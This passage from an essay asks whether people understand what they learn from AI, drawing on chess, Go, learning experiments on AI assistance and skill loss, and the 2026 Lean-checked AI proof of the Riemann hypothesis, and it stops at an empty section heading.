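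The four grandmasters who took part were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on those concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
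|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it attacked a knight. Black pushed a pawn to drive it away, and the bishop retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later White could give up its queen, the most powerful piece, for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would have been losing.

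Anyone who follows this can say why the bishop's detour works and what would have made it fail, which is much of what Hills asks for. Some of the grandmasters' written comments suggest that they understood individual moves this well. One explained that a quiet queen move kept an enemy knight out, protected a pawn, and prepared for a pawn advance on the other side of the board. It is less clear that they understood the concepts behind the moves. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a single concept had in common, and warn that their descriptions may not capture it. The grandmasters may have gained a feel for a kind of position that neither they nor the researchers could put into words. They could adapt what they had learned to the final puzzles, which were new. The researchers also asked them to summarize their thinking at each stage, but scored only their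 moves.

The gain is also uncertain, because only four players were tested and the final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. Schut and colleagues say that seeing AlphaZero's answers may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think world champions do this anyway. A comparison group that spent the same time on other surprising positions would have helped rule this out. The researchers call their result a proof of concept, which seems about right.

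### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers far more data. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first sixty moves of each game. They used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. If KataGo's move gave the player a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's own move gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

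The scores for Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and similar programs became available the following year. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first move to leave a familiar sequence scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. Afterwards, it scored only about 0.1 points lower.

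Other things changed in professional Go over those years, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. But the review *Computers and chess masters* reports that players in the South Korean army who had no access to the new programs didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also reports that younger players improved much more than older ones.

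Players could have improved by copying Go programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched the programs' choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the programs' solutions and keep using them. Shin and colleagues tested the simplest version of this explanation, that players had memorized the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of the human moves in their data matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games no longer followed any known sequence by move 21. Players also responded better when their opponents departed from the program's choices, where a memorized sequence would no longer have helped.

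These tests make it unlikely that players only memorized moves, but players can copy habits too. After 2016, for instance, many professionals began to invade the corners of the board much earlier, as the programs do. A player who picked up this habit could use it well in positions he had never seen, without being able to say why it works. A move can also differ from the program's first choice even though the program rates it almost as highly. And the records contain only moves, so they can't show whether players could explain them.

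The players probably did gain some understanding. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, serious players everywhere now use these programs for teaching and for reviewing games. A player reviewing a game can try her own move, see how the program answers it, and work out what was wrong. Although the program gives no reasons in words, she can test her own reasons against its moves. This fits the middle view, since she gets the evidence from the machine and does the explaining herself.

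### Passing on a strategy and putting it into words

Two experiments from 2025 tested people who weren't experts. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people play a game of ten moves through a network, winning or losing points on each move. A player who always took the best immediate reward could win 200 points ten times, for a total of 2,000. A player who accepted three losses of 50 points could reach a part of the network with seven rewards of 400, for a total of 2,650. In the groups without machines, only one of 600 participants discovered this second strategy.

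The researchers arranged the players in groups of five "generations", and each player after the first generation learned by watching someone from the one before. In fifteen groups, the first generation included three machine players that had found the strategy by trial and error. People in all fifteen groups learned it from them, and in nine groups it survived to the last generation, though only the first had included machines. Every network was new to the player, so nobody could succeed by repeating a sequence of moves. People in groups that had started with machines outscored people in the other groups by about 400 points in the first generation of learners, but the advantage shrank to about 230 points by the last.

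The players also wrote down how they had approached the game. About 30 to 50 per cent of the learners in each generation of the machine groups mentioned accepting losses on purpose. This is better evidence of explanation than the Go records provide, but falls short of what Hills requires. Someone who understood the strategy would say not only "take the losses first" but also that the losses lead to the part of the network with the largest rewards. The researchers counted answers with or without that reason. The strategy is also simple enough to state in a sentence. When the researchers tried strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves, people couldn't learn them or pass them on.

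The machines in that experiment only demonstrated what to do. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested explanations in words. They taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults into two equal groups. With eight possible faults, such a test leaves four whatever the result, whereas a test that singles out one fault will usually leave seven. In terms of information, a test that separates a fraction *p* of equally likely faults from the rest is worth

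$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. That is 1 bit for the even split and about 0.54 for the test that singles out one fault.

A computer program learned this strategy from examples. One group read explanations of it written by language models, another read short explanations by human experts, and a third had only practice and feedback. All three groups then tried new circuits, and after that tried to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list, two problems with the same structure. Among the 144 people in the analysis, the three groups didn't differ significantly on any of the problems.

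Among people who had done well on their first attempt, Ai and colleagues found that those who read the experts' explanations did better on the circuits than the others, while those who read the language models' explanations did no better than those who had practised alone. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so the result needs repeating. They suspect that the language models wrote too much. Earlier studies had found that an explanation can do harm when following it takes more effort than solving the problem unaided. A panel of three language models nevertheless rated explanations like the language models' higher than the more compact ones that researchers had written for earlier studies, but two of the three had themselves written explanations for the trial.

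This result is a reason not to assume that an explanation has taught someone something because it reads well. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do now, because the explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, and participants couldn't ask questions about the explanations. Someone who can tell a machine "I don't see why the test should split them evenly" may learn much more from it than someone who reads a fixed page. As in the chess study, the scores measured only whether people chose well in new cases, not whether they could explain their choices.

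### What would settle the matter

So far, people have learned from machines and adapted what they learned to new cases, but there is much less evidence that they could explain it. A better experiment would start with something only a machine had discovered. Researchers could randomly assign learners to see only the machine's answers, to question the machine about them, to study an expert's explanation, or to practise alone for the same amount of time. Some weeks later, without the machine, the learners would explain the idea in their own words, apply it to new cases, and identify cases where it fails. If those who had questioned the machine did best on all three tasks, it would be hard to deny that they had gained understanding from it. Hills could still say that they had built the understanding themselves, and Boyd that they had received it, but their disagreement would then be mostly about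 wording.

The experiment would also need ideas that nobody had selected for being easy to teach. Pierucci and colleagues, who suspect that some patterns inside a model match no human concept, contrast these with ideas that people are unlikely to think of but can follow once someone states them. The strategy of taking losses first is clearly of the second kind. AlphaZero's concepts are harder to classify, and the grandmasters saw only those that had passed a test of teachability. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, may show how much such a test would leave out. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that biologists use its predictions but, unlike Go players with AlphaGo, haven't gained new intuitions from it.

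Researchers could take a random sample of a machine's discoveries and measure how many of them people can learn to explain and adapt. If people could learn most of them, machines could supply understanding along with answers. If people could learn only a small fraction, they might understand more every year and still understand a shrinking share of the results they relied on.

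## Whether ready answers reduce how much people understand

People can learn from a machine's explanation, but often they only want its answer. Taking only the answer could affect their understanding in three ways. A student who has AI do her algebra homework might learn less algebra than if she had done it herself. An accountant who hands over work she mastered years ago might gradually lose the ability to do it. Either might also think she understands more than she does.

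Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of the evidence, separates what people can do with AI from what they can do without it. Let $K_0$ be a person's unaided ability before she uses AI, and $K_1$ her unaided ability afterwards. The change is

$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0.$$

Someone who uses AI might learn less than she would have without it, lose a skill she already had, or think she understands more than she does. The work she does with AI's help can improve even while her own ability stays the same or declines.

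### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students reviewing mathematics they had already covered in class. Students first worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group could also use "GPT Base", which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Another had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints instead of solutions. The rest had no AI. Everyone then solved problems without AI.

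During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. Once the researchers took the tools away, the GPT Base group did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues say that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but despite their much higher practice scores, its users don't seem to have ended up better at mathematics than students who had practised alone.

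Teachers also helped write the instructions for GPT Tutor, so the experiment can't show that withholding solutions alone caused the difference in results. GPT-4 made more mistakes in mathematics than current models do, and some students may have learned from wrong answers. The final problems tested whether students could solve them, not whether they could explain why a method worked.

### Learning a programming library

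Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. The developers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All could read instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All the developers then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, say what a piece of code did, and answer questions about the ideas behind Trio.

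The group with AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or roughly 0.75 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average developer with AI did worse than about three quarters of those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught the developers how Trio works. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

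Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it:

| What the developers did | Number | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the code to the assistant | 4 | 35% |
| Had the assistant check and fix their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
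| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |

The two people in the last row also let the AI write their code, but then made sure they understood it. Retyping the assistant's code was no better than pasting it. Thinking about the answer seems to matter more than producing it. But the groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

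Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour and covered one software library, and they tested participants immediately afterward. They paid a flat fee and told participants to work as fast as they could, so participants had little reason to learn anything they didn't need. The AI assistant, GPT-4o, is now out of date, and Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools that write software with less human involvement to reduce learning further.

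### Reading a summary and searching the web

Schools and employers can compare AI with no help, but for someone with a question at home, the usual alternative is a web search. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) summarizes seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, in which the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared the two. Melumad describes the design in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. People learned about a topic, such as growing vegetables, either from a language model or by following links from a Google search, and then wrote advice for a friend.

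People who had used the language model reported shallower knowledge. The researchers also showed the advice to 1,501 other people without saying how the writers had learned about the topic. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025), these readers found the advice from language-model users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

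Melumad and Yun found a difference even when both groups saw the same core facts. They think people who search have to find sources, compare them and combine the information, whereas people who read a summary don't. But advice is an indirect measure of understanding, because a writer can know a lot and write little. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* also points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People with a real garden to plant might have asked the language model more questions.

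### Trials that found gains

Other researchers have found that AI helps people learn. Fan describes a trial in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of the 211 participants an AI assistant and later tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked it to explain concepts gained the most, while people who had used it to produce text lost their advantage once they had to work alone. Barcaui, however, gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

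AI can help people learn without holding a conversation with them. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the people given ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than those given none, but their gains didn't differ significantly from those of people given the tutors' help.

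AI can also judge a learner's own work. In another trial in Fan's review, Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise responding with empathy while AI assessed and guided their attempts. The participants improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

Reviews that pool many studies report better results than the trials with high-school students and developers. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large reviews from 2025 associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 trials of language models as personal study aids, with 955 students in total, and finds an average gain in knowledge of about half a standard deviation. But the results varied so much that another trial could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.8 standard deviations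 to a gain of 1.9, and the review gives the evidence its lowest certainty rating.

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Fan says that reviews that separate performance with AI from later performance without it find a short-term boost and uncertain lasting benefits. In one experiment with 117 people, ChatGPT raised essay scores but made no detectable difference to how much people knew afterwards. Small samples are another problem. In a review of 56 studies, only 21 per cent had enough participants to detect the effects they were testing for.

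People also don't necessarily learn more when AI does less. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of feedback over a semester. Students who received only questions to reflect on often did nothing with them, while those who received specific directions were much more likely to revise their work.

### Losing a skill one already has

Most of these experiments concern people who were still learning. But *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, which adults have usually practised for years. AI help improved people's work, but once it was removed, they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

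Someone who gives up on a problem about fractions hasn't necessarily forgotten how fractions work. Liu suggests that people had come to expect immediate answers and so were less willing to struggle. The trials are too short to show whether this reluctance wears off after a day without AI or grows with months of use.

A study of doctors provides longer-term evidence. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in about 28 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and about 22 per cent afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so the decline is hard to explain as a failure to learn. But the researchers didn't assign AI use at random, and the doctors' workload or the mix of patients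 may have changed too.

Spotting an adenoma also depends mostly on perception. A doctor who starts to miss more of them may still understand what they are and why they matter as well as she did before.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated their understanding again, and their ratings fell. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

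A person may believe she understands a zip, because she uses one every day and can see its parts, until she has to explain what makes the teeth lock. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise say that adults recognize the illusion through trying to explain. Hills lists explaining something in one's own words among the things understanding requires, so asking for an explanation is a fair, if partial, test of understanding. But discovering a particular gap may not be the only reason people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining one thing can also lower people's ratings of their understanding of something unrelated.

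AI could strengthen the illusion of understanding by giving people fluent explanations that they never have to produce themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up, and Sloman and Rabb's experiments give this some support. The paper also predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes looking things up easier.

The experiments with AI give it mixed support. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI in the mathematics experiment were too optimistic about how much they had learned. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who used AI reported learning less than those who didn't, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps. Melumad and Yun's participants also rated their knowledge from the language model as shallower. So people can often tell that they have learned less, but they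 may still overrate what they have learned. Someone who lowers her rating from 6 to 5 is still overconfident if an accurate rating would be 3. To find out, researchers would need to have people rate their understanding before and after explaining the subject, as Rozenblit and Keil did, and compare those who had studied with AI to those who had studied without it.

### Illusions of understanding in science

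Scientists could make the same mistake about whole fields. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. A biologist whose model accurately predicts protein shapes may think she understands why proteins fold as they do. A psychologist who replaces volunteers with a language model may think he is studying all of human behaviour, rather than only what the model can imitate in text. And a journal editor who uses AI to judge papers may think its judgments are neutral, although they reflect the data and choices that went into it.

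Messeri and Crockett also worry that scientists will favour the questions and methods that suit AI. They compare this to growing a single crop, which is efficient until a disease arrives that the crop can't resist. If every laboratory uses similar tools, fewer people will be able to notice what those tools miss.

There is some evidence that research is narrowing. Heidari and Mohseni cite work linking AI with rising scientific output and a smaller range of topics. That would be concerning even if scientists knew about it, but it is an illusion only if they are mistaken about how much they are covering. Similarly, a shallow explanation involves an illusion only if scientists are mistaken about how much it explains. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that every scientific explanation leaves something out, so an incomplete explanation doesn't show that anyone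 is deceived. He recommends that scientists state their theories in formal models and register their predictions before they collect data. A biologist who thinks she understands folding could test her understanding by predicting what a particular mutation will do, and why, before she consults the model.

### Why the tests take the tool away

These experiments mostly measure learning by how well people perform without AI. That is the right way to find out whether they understand less, but someone who cares only about results may ask why performance without AI matters. High-school students with GPT Base solved far more practice problems than students without AI. Someone who cares only about results could argue that, if these students will always have AI, the practice problems are a better guide to their future performance than the test they took without it.

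The researchers mostly give practical reasons to value understanding. Bastani and colleagues say that people have to check what AI produces because it makes mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin say that programmers need to supervise it. On that view, the most worrying result is that developers who used AI fell furthest behind at finding errors, the skill they would need most. But the argument gets weaker as AI makes fewer errors or gets better at finding its own.

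Those who value understanding for its own sake would count the lower scores as a loss even if the students never had to do without AI again. As with other kinds of delegation, the loss might be worth it if people used the time they saved to understand something else. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment would have had little time for this, since on average AI didn't save them a significant amount. A larger trial could measure such gains and losses more precisely, but it couldn't show that either matters for its own sake.

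The results also show that people don't have to choose between using AI and understanding. Designers can build tools that give hints, explain their answers, or comment on a learner's own attempt. But a student with a hint-giving tutor can still ask an ordinary chatbot for the solution. Fan reports that in nearly half of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, students gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. That is sensible for a student who only wants finished homework, but one who wants to understand algebra can ask the same chatbot why each step works, then close it and try the next problem herself.

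## A proof that was checked but not understood: the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The next day specialists in computer-checked proof declared the proof correct. According to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*, nobody yet understood how it worked.

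This is close to the oracle, except that Alpöge published every step of the reasoning, in a form that no person could take in.

### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They turn up irregularly, but Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula for roughly how many there are below a given number. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the figures for a million. There are 78,498 primes below it and the formula gives about 78,627, so the error is about 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error always stays small. For every *x* above about 2,700,

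$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi},$$

where π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) is the estimate. At a million, the right-hand side is about 550.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, in terms of what mathematicians now call the Riemann zeta function. For suitable numbers *s* it is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

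and there is a standard way to extend it to almost all complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The same function can also be written as a product with one factor for each prime, which is why it contains information about them. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of exactly one half. The generalized Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which help mathematicians count particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7. As Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* sets out, the original hypothesis is the simplest case of the generalized one.

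Computers had already checked the first ten trillion of these points, and most mathematicians believed the hypothesis. They wanted a proof largely for what it might teach them. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that people prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

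### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check step by step. He didn't publish a readable paper. He thought it would be wrong to post an unreadable text written by AI, and he said he felt guilty about offering no explanation. In his note, he mentioned a draft of more than 250,000 pages, a figure several newspapers repeated. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later said he had been joking.

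Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses a tool from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out how many the argument needed. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that his description of them, which relied on a summary by Claude, "might make zero sense".

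### What the checkers established

A proof checker can still mislead people in at least two ways. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that someone who can't prove a claim in Lean can write "sorry" in place of the proof and carry on. Code that runs may therefore be missing part of the proof. The formal statement may also not mean what people think it means. If someone had defined the zeta function wrongly, the checker might accept a valid proof of something nobody cares about.

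*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) addresses both problems. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted and Loeffler and Stoll had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

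The communities certified only the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. The evidence for the generalized hypothesis comes from a log of computer checks that Andrew Sutherland published at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) both report that the checks covered all Dirichlet L-functions but not wider families.

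The blog Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions critics who found "vacuous" definitions midway through the proof. A vacuous definition might describe a kind of object that doesn't exist, so that any claim about all such objects is trivially true. This can't undermine the final theorem, because its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and every step still has to follow. But it can seriously hinder understanding of the proof, because it could easily mislead a reader, who might study a result with an impressive name and not notice that it has almost no content.

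Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, ask what mathematicians had gained when the proof was certified. Mathematicians could now say publicly why they accepted the theorem, but they still had to find out why the argument worked, which of its ideas mattered and where else those ideas might lead. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, had hoped for this understanding. In International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

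This case was unusual because the proof had been checked but not understood, not because the code was long. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude also produced some 14 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, in eleven days. Hardly anyone will read those either, but specialists have understood Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem since the 1990s. Mathematicians can also understand a proof that no computer has checked. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked Lean users to check a theorem he had proved himself. He thought it might be his most important, and wrote that he had "better be sure it's correct" (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

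### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers began trying to shrink the proof almost immediately. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that deleting unused code would have removed only about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. But the volunteers found that the final argument took up just 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest built the tools for that argument, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. This was encouraging, because specialists could skip the mathematics they already knew.

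On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions, again written by Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and includes a guide for readers, and the other has about 76,000 lines. Sernau says he expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for things to simplify, and then condensed it again. Some parts of the old argument had to be replaced with new ones. Both versions prove the same main theorems, and independent checkers have accepted them. When they came out, no mathematician had read either version in full.

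Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has probably done the most to explain the argument. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says that he has broken it into 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by something large but can't be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. Someone who sees this has begun to understand the method but is still far from understanding why it forces the zeros of the zeta function onto a line.

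Rubinstein's written account, prepared with help from several AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still incomplete. Other people's accounts, also produced largely with AI, run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. By the end of November nobody had documented a serious error in the proof or completed an independent human review of these accounts. Axiom Math had also announced an extension to some wider families of functions. Its proof assumes three outside theorems, and people still had to confirm that the code states them correctly. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

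### Masullo's manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a proposed proof by Alessandro Masullo. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) describes it as "all human, with no AI". Masullo had begun work on the problem nearly twelve years earlier, in the first year of his doctorate. In his 940-page draft, he aims to cover a wider family of functions than Alpöge's proof does.

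The draft wasn't finished. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, page 522 has a note reminding the author to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported possible problems found with the help of AI. He took no position on whether the strategy was correct. thezvi writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself considers the draft far from ready.

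The Lean code gives mathematicians very good reason to believe the theorem, while Masullo's draft gives them almost none. But Masullo can explain what each part of his draft is for. In the introduction, he sketches how he hopes to get from a formula about the zeros to a conclusion about where they lie. A reader who gets stuck can ask him why he chose one approach over another, and he can probably describe the ones that failed.

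But if his strategy contains an error he can't repair, his draft doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. He would be like the homeowner who blames an arsonist for a fire that the wiring caused, except that his conclusion would be correct. He might still understand a great deal about these functions. If the strategy works, mathematicians will have a second proof and perhaps a better explanation, since two proofs of a theorem can reveal different reasons for it.

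### Releasing a proof before anyone can explain it

Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate and spent months reviewing the draft, was unhappy about its early release. He said Alpöge's announcement had forced them to either publish unfinished work or stay silent and let people conclude that human creativity now depends on AI. Normally Masullo would have had time to correct mistakes and strengthen the argument before releasing it.

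Another objection to what Alpöge did, which doesn't involve Masullo, is that mathematicians expect the author of a proof to understand it and answer questions about it. Hadari and Koberda say a paper has traditionally been evidence of this understanding. Alpöge could vouch for his theorem because computers had checked the proof, but he couldn't explain all of it. Anthropic had handled an earlier result by Claude about the zeta function differently. It says Alpöge and a colleague examined that work to understand it and see how it related to what people already knew.

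There is a good case for releasing the proof anyway. Alpöge was open about what he didn't understand, and outsiders could check the code within a day. People who knew more than he did about some of the mathematics could start explaining it. Many other theorems depend on the generalized hypothesis, and the mathematicians who proved them had an interest in learning that it was true. But the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, so waiting a few months would have done little harm. The case for releasing the code seems stronger than the case for releasing it so suddenly. A short warning to others working on the problem might have answered much of Conrad's complaint.

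### The four-colour theorem and what proofs are for

Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. The computer then confirmed that none of these could appear in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map exists.

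In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) objected that no mathematician could survey the whole proof of the four-color theorem. He thought people who accepted it were relying partly on evidence about a machine, as scientists rely on experiments. He imagined a community on Mars whose greatest mathematician, Simon, stops giving proofs and announces that he has verified a result. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer has the same form, although people may have much better evidence that the computer is reliable.

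For the Riemann hypothesis that evidence is unusually good, because so many separate checkers agree. After one day, the evidence for Alpöge's proof was stronger than the evidence for Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had been for years. Georges Gonthier completed a formal check of that theorem only in 2005. But Appel and Haken understood their strategy and used a computer to work through the cases, whereas Claude supplied some of the central ideas of Alpöge's proof. That could be good for people who want an explanation, since a list of cases may contain no further idea to find. Fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, there is still no proof of the four-colour theorem that people can check by hand. A worry that William Thurston raised in 1994 applies more to the new proof than Tymoczko's does.

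Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems so quickly about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the field. He thought there were still good questions to work on, but his papers hadn't given others enough of the background they needed to think about the subject as he did. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping other people learn how he thought.

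AI could have the same effect on many fields at once. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of mathematical problems. Unlike Alpöge's code, many of these contained sophisticated explanations in ordinary prose, though people still had to verify individual results. Hadari and Koberda say that mathematicians couldn't keep up with the volume, and that their reactions ranged from apathy to revulsion. Some also began to organize seminars and write their own accounts of the results. Those efforts support Thurston's view of what mathematicians want, but the volume of manuscripts shows that AI can produce theorems faster than people have time to understand them.

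### What each position finds missing

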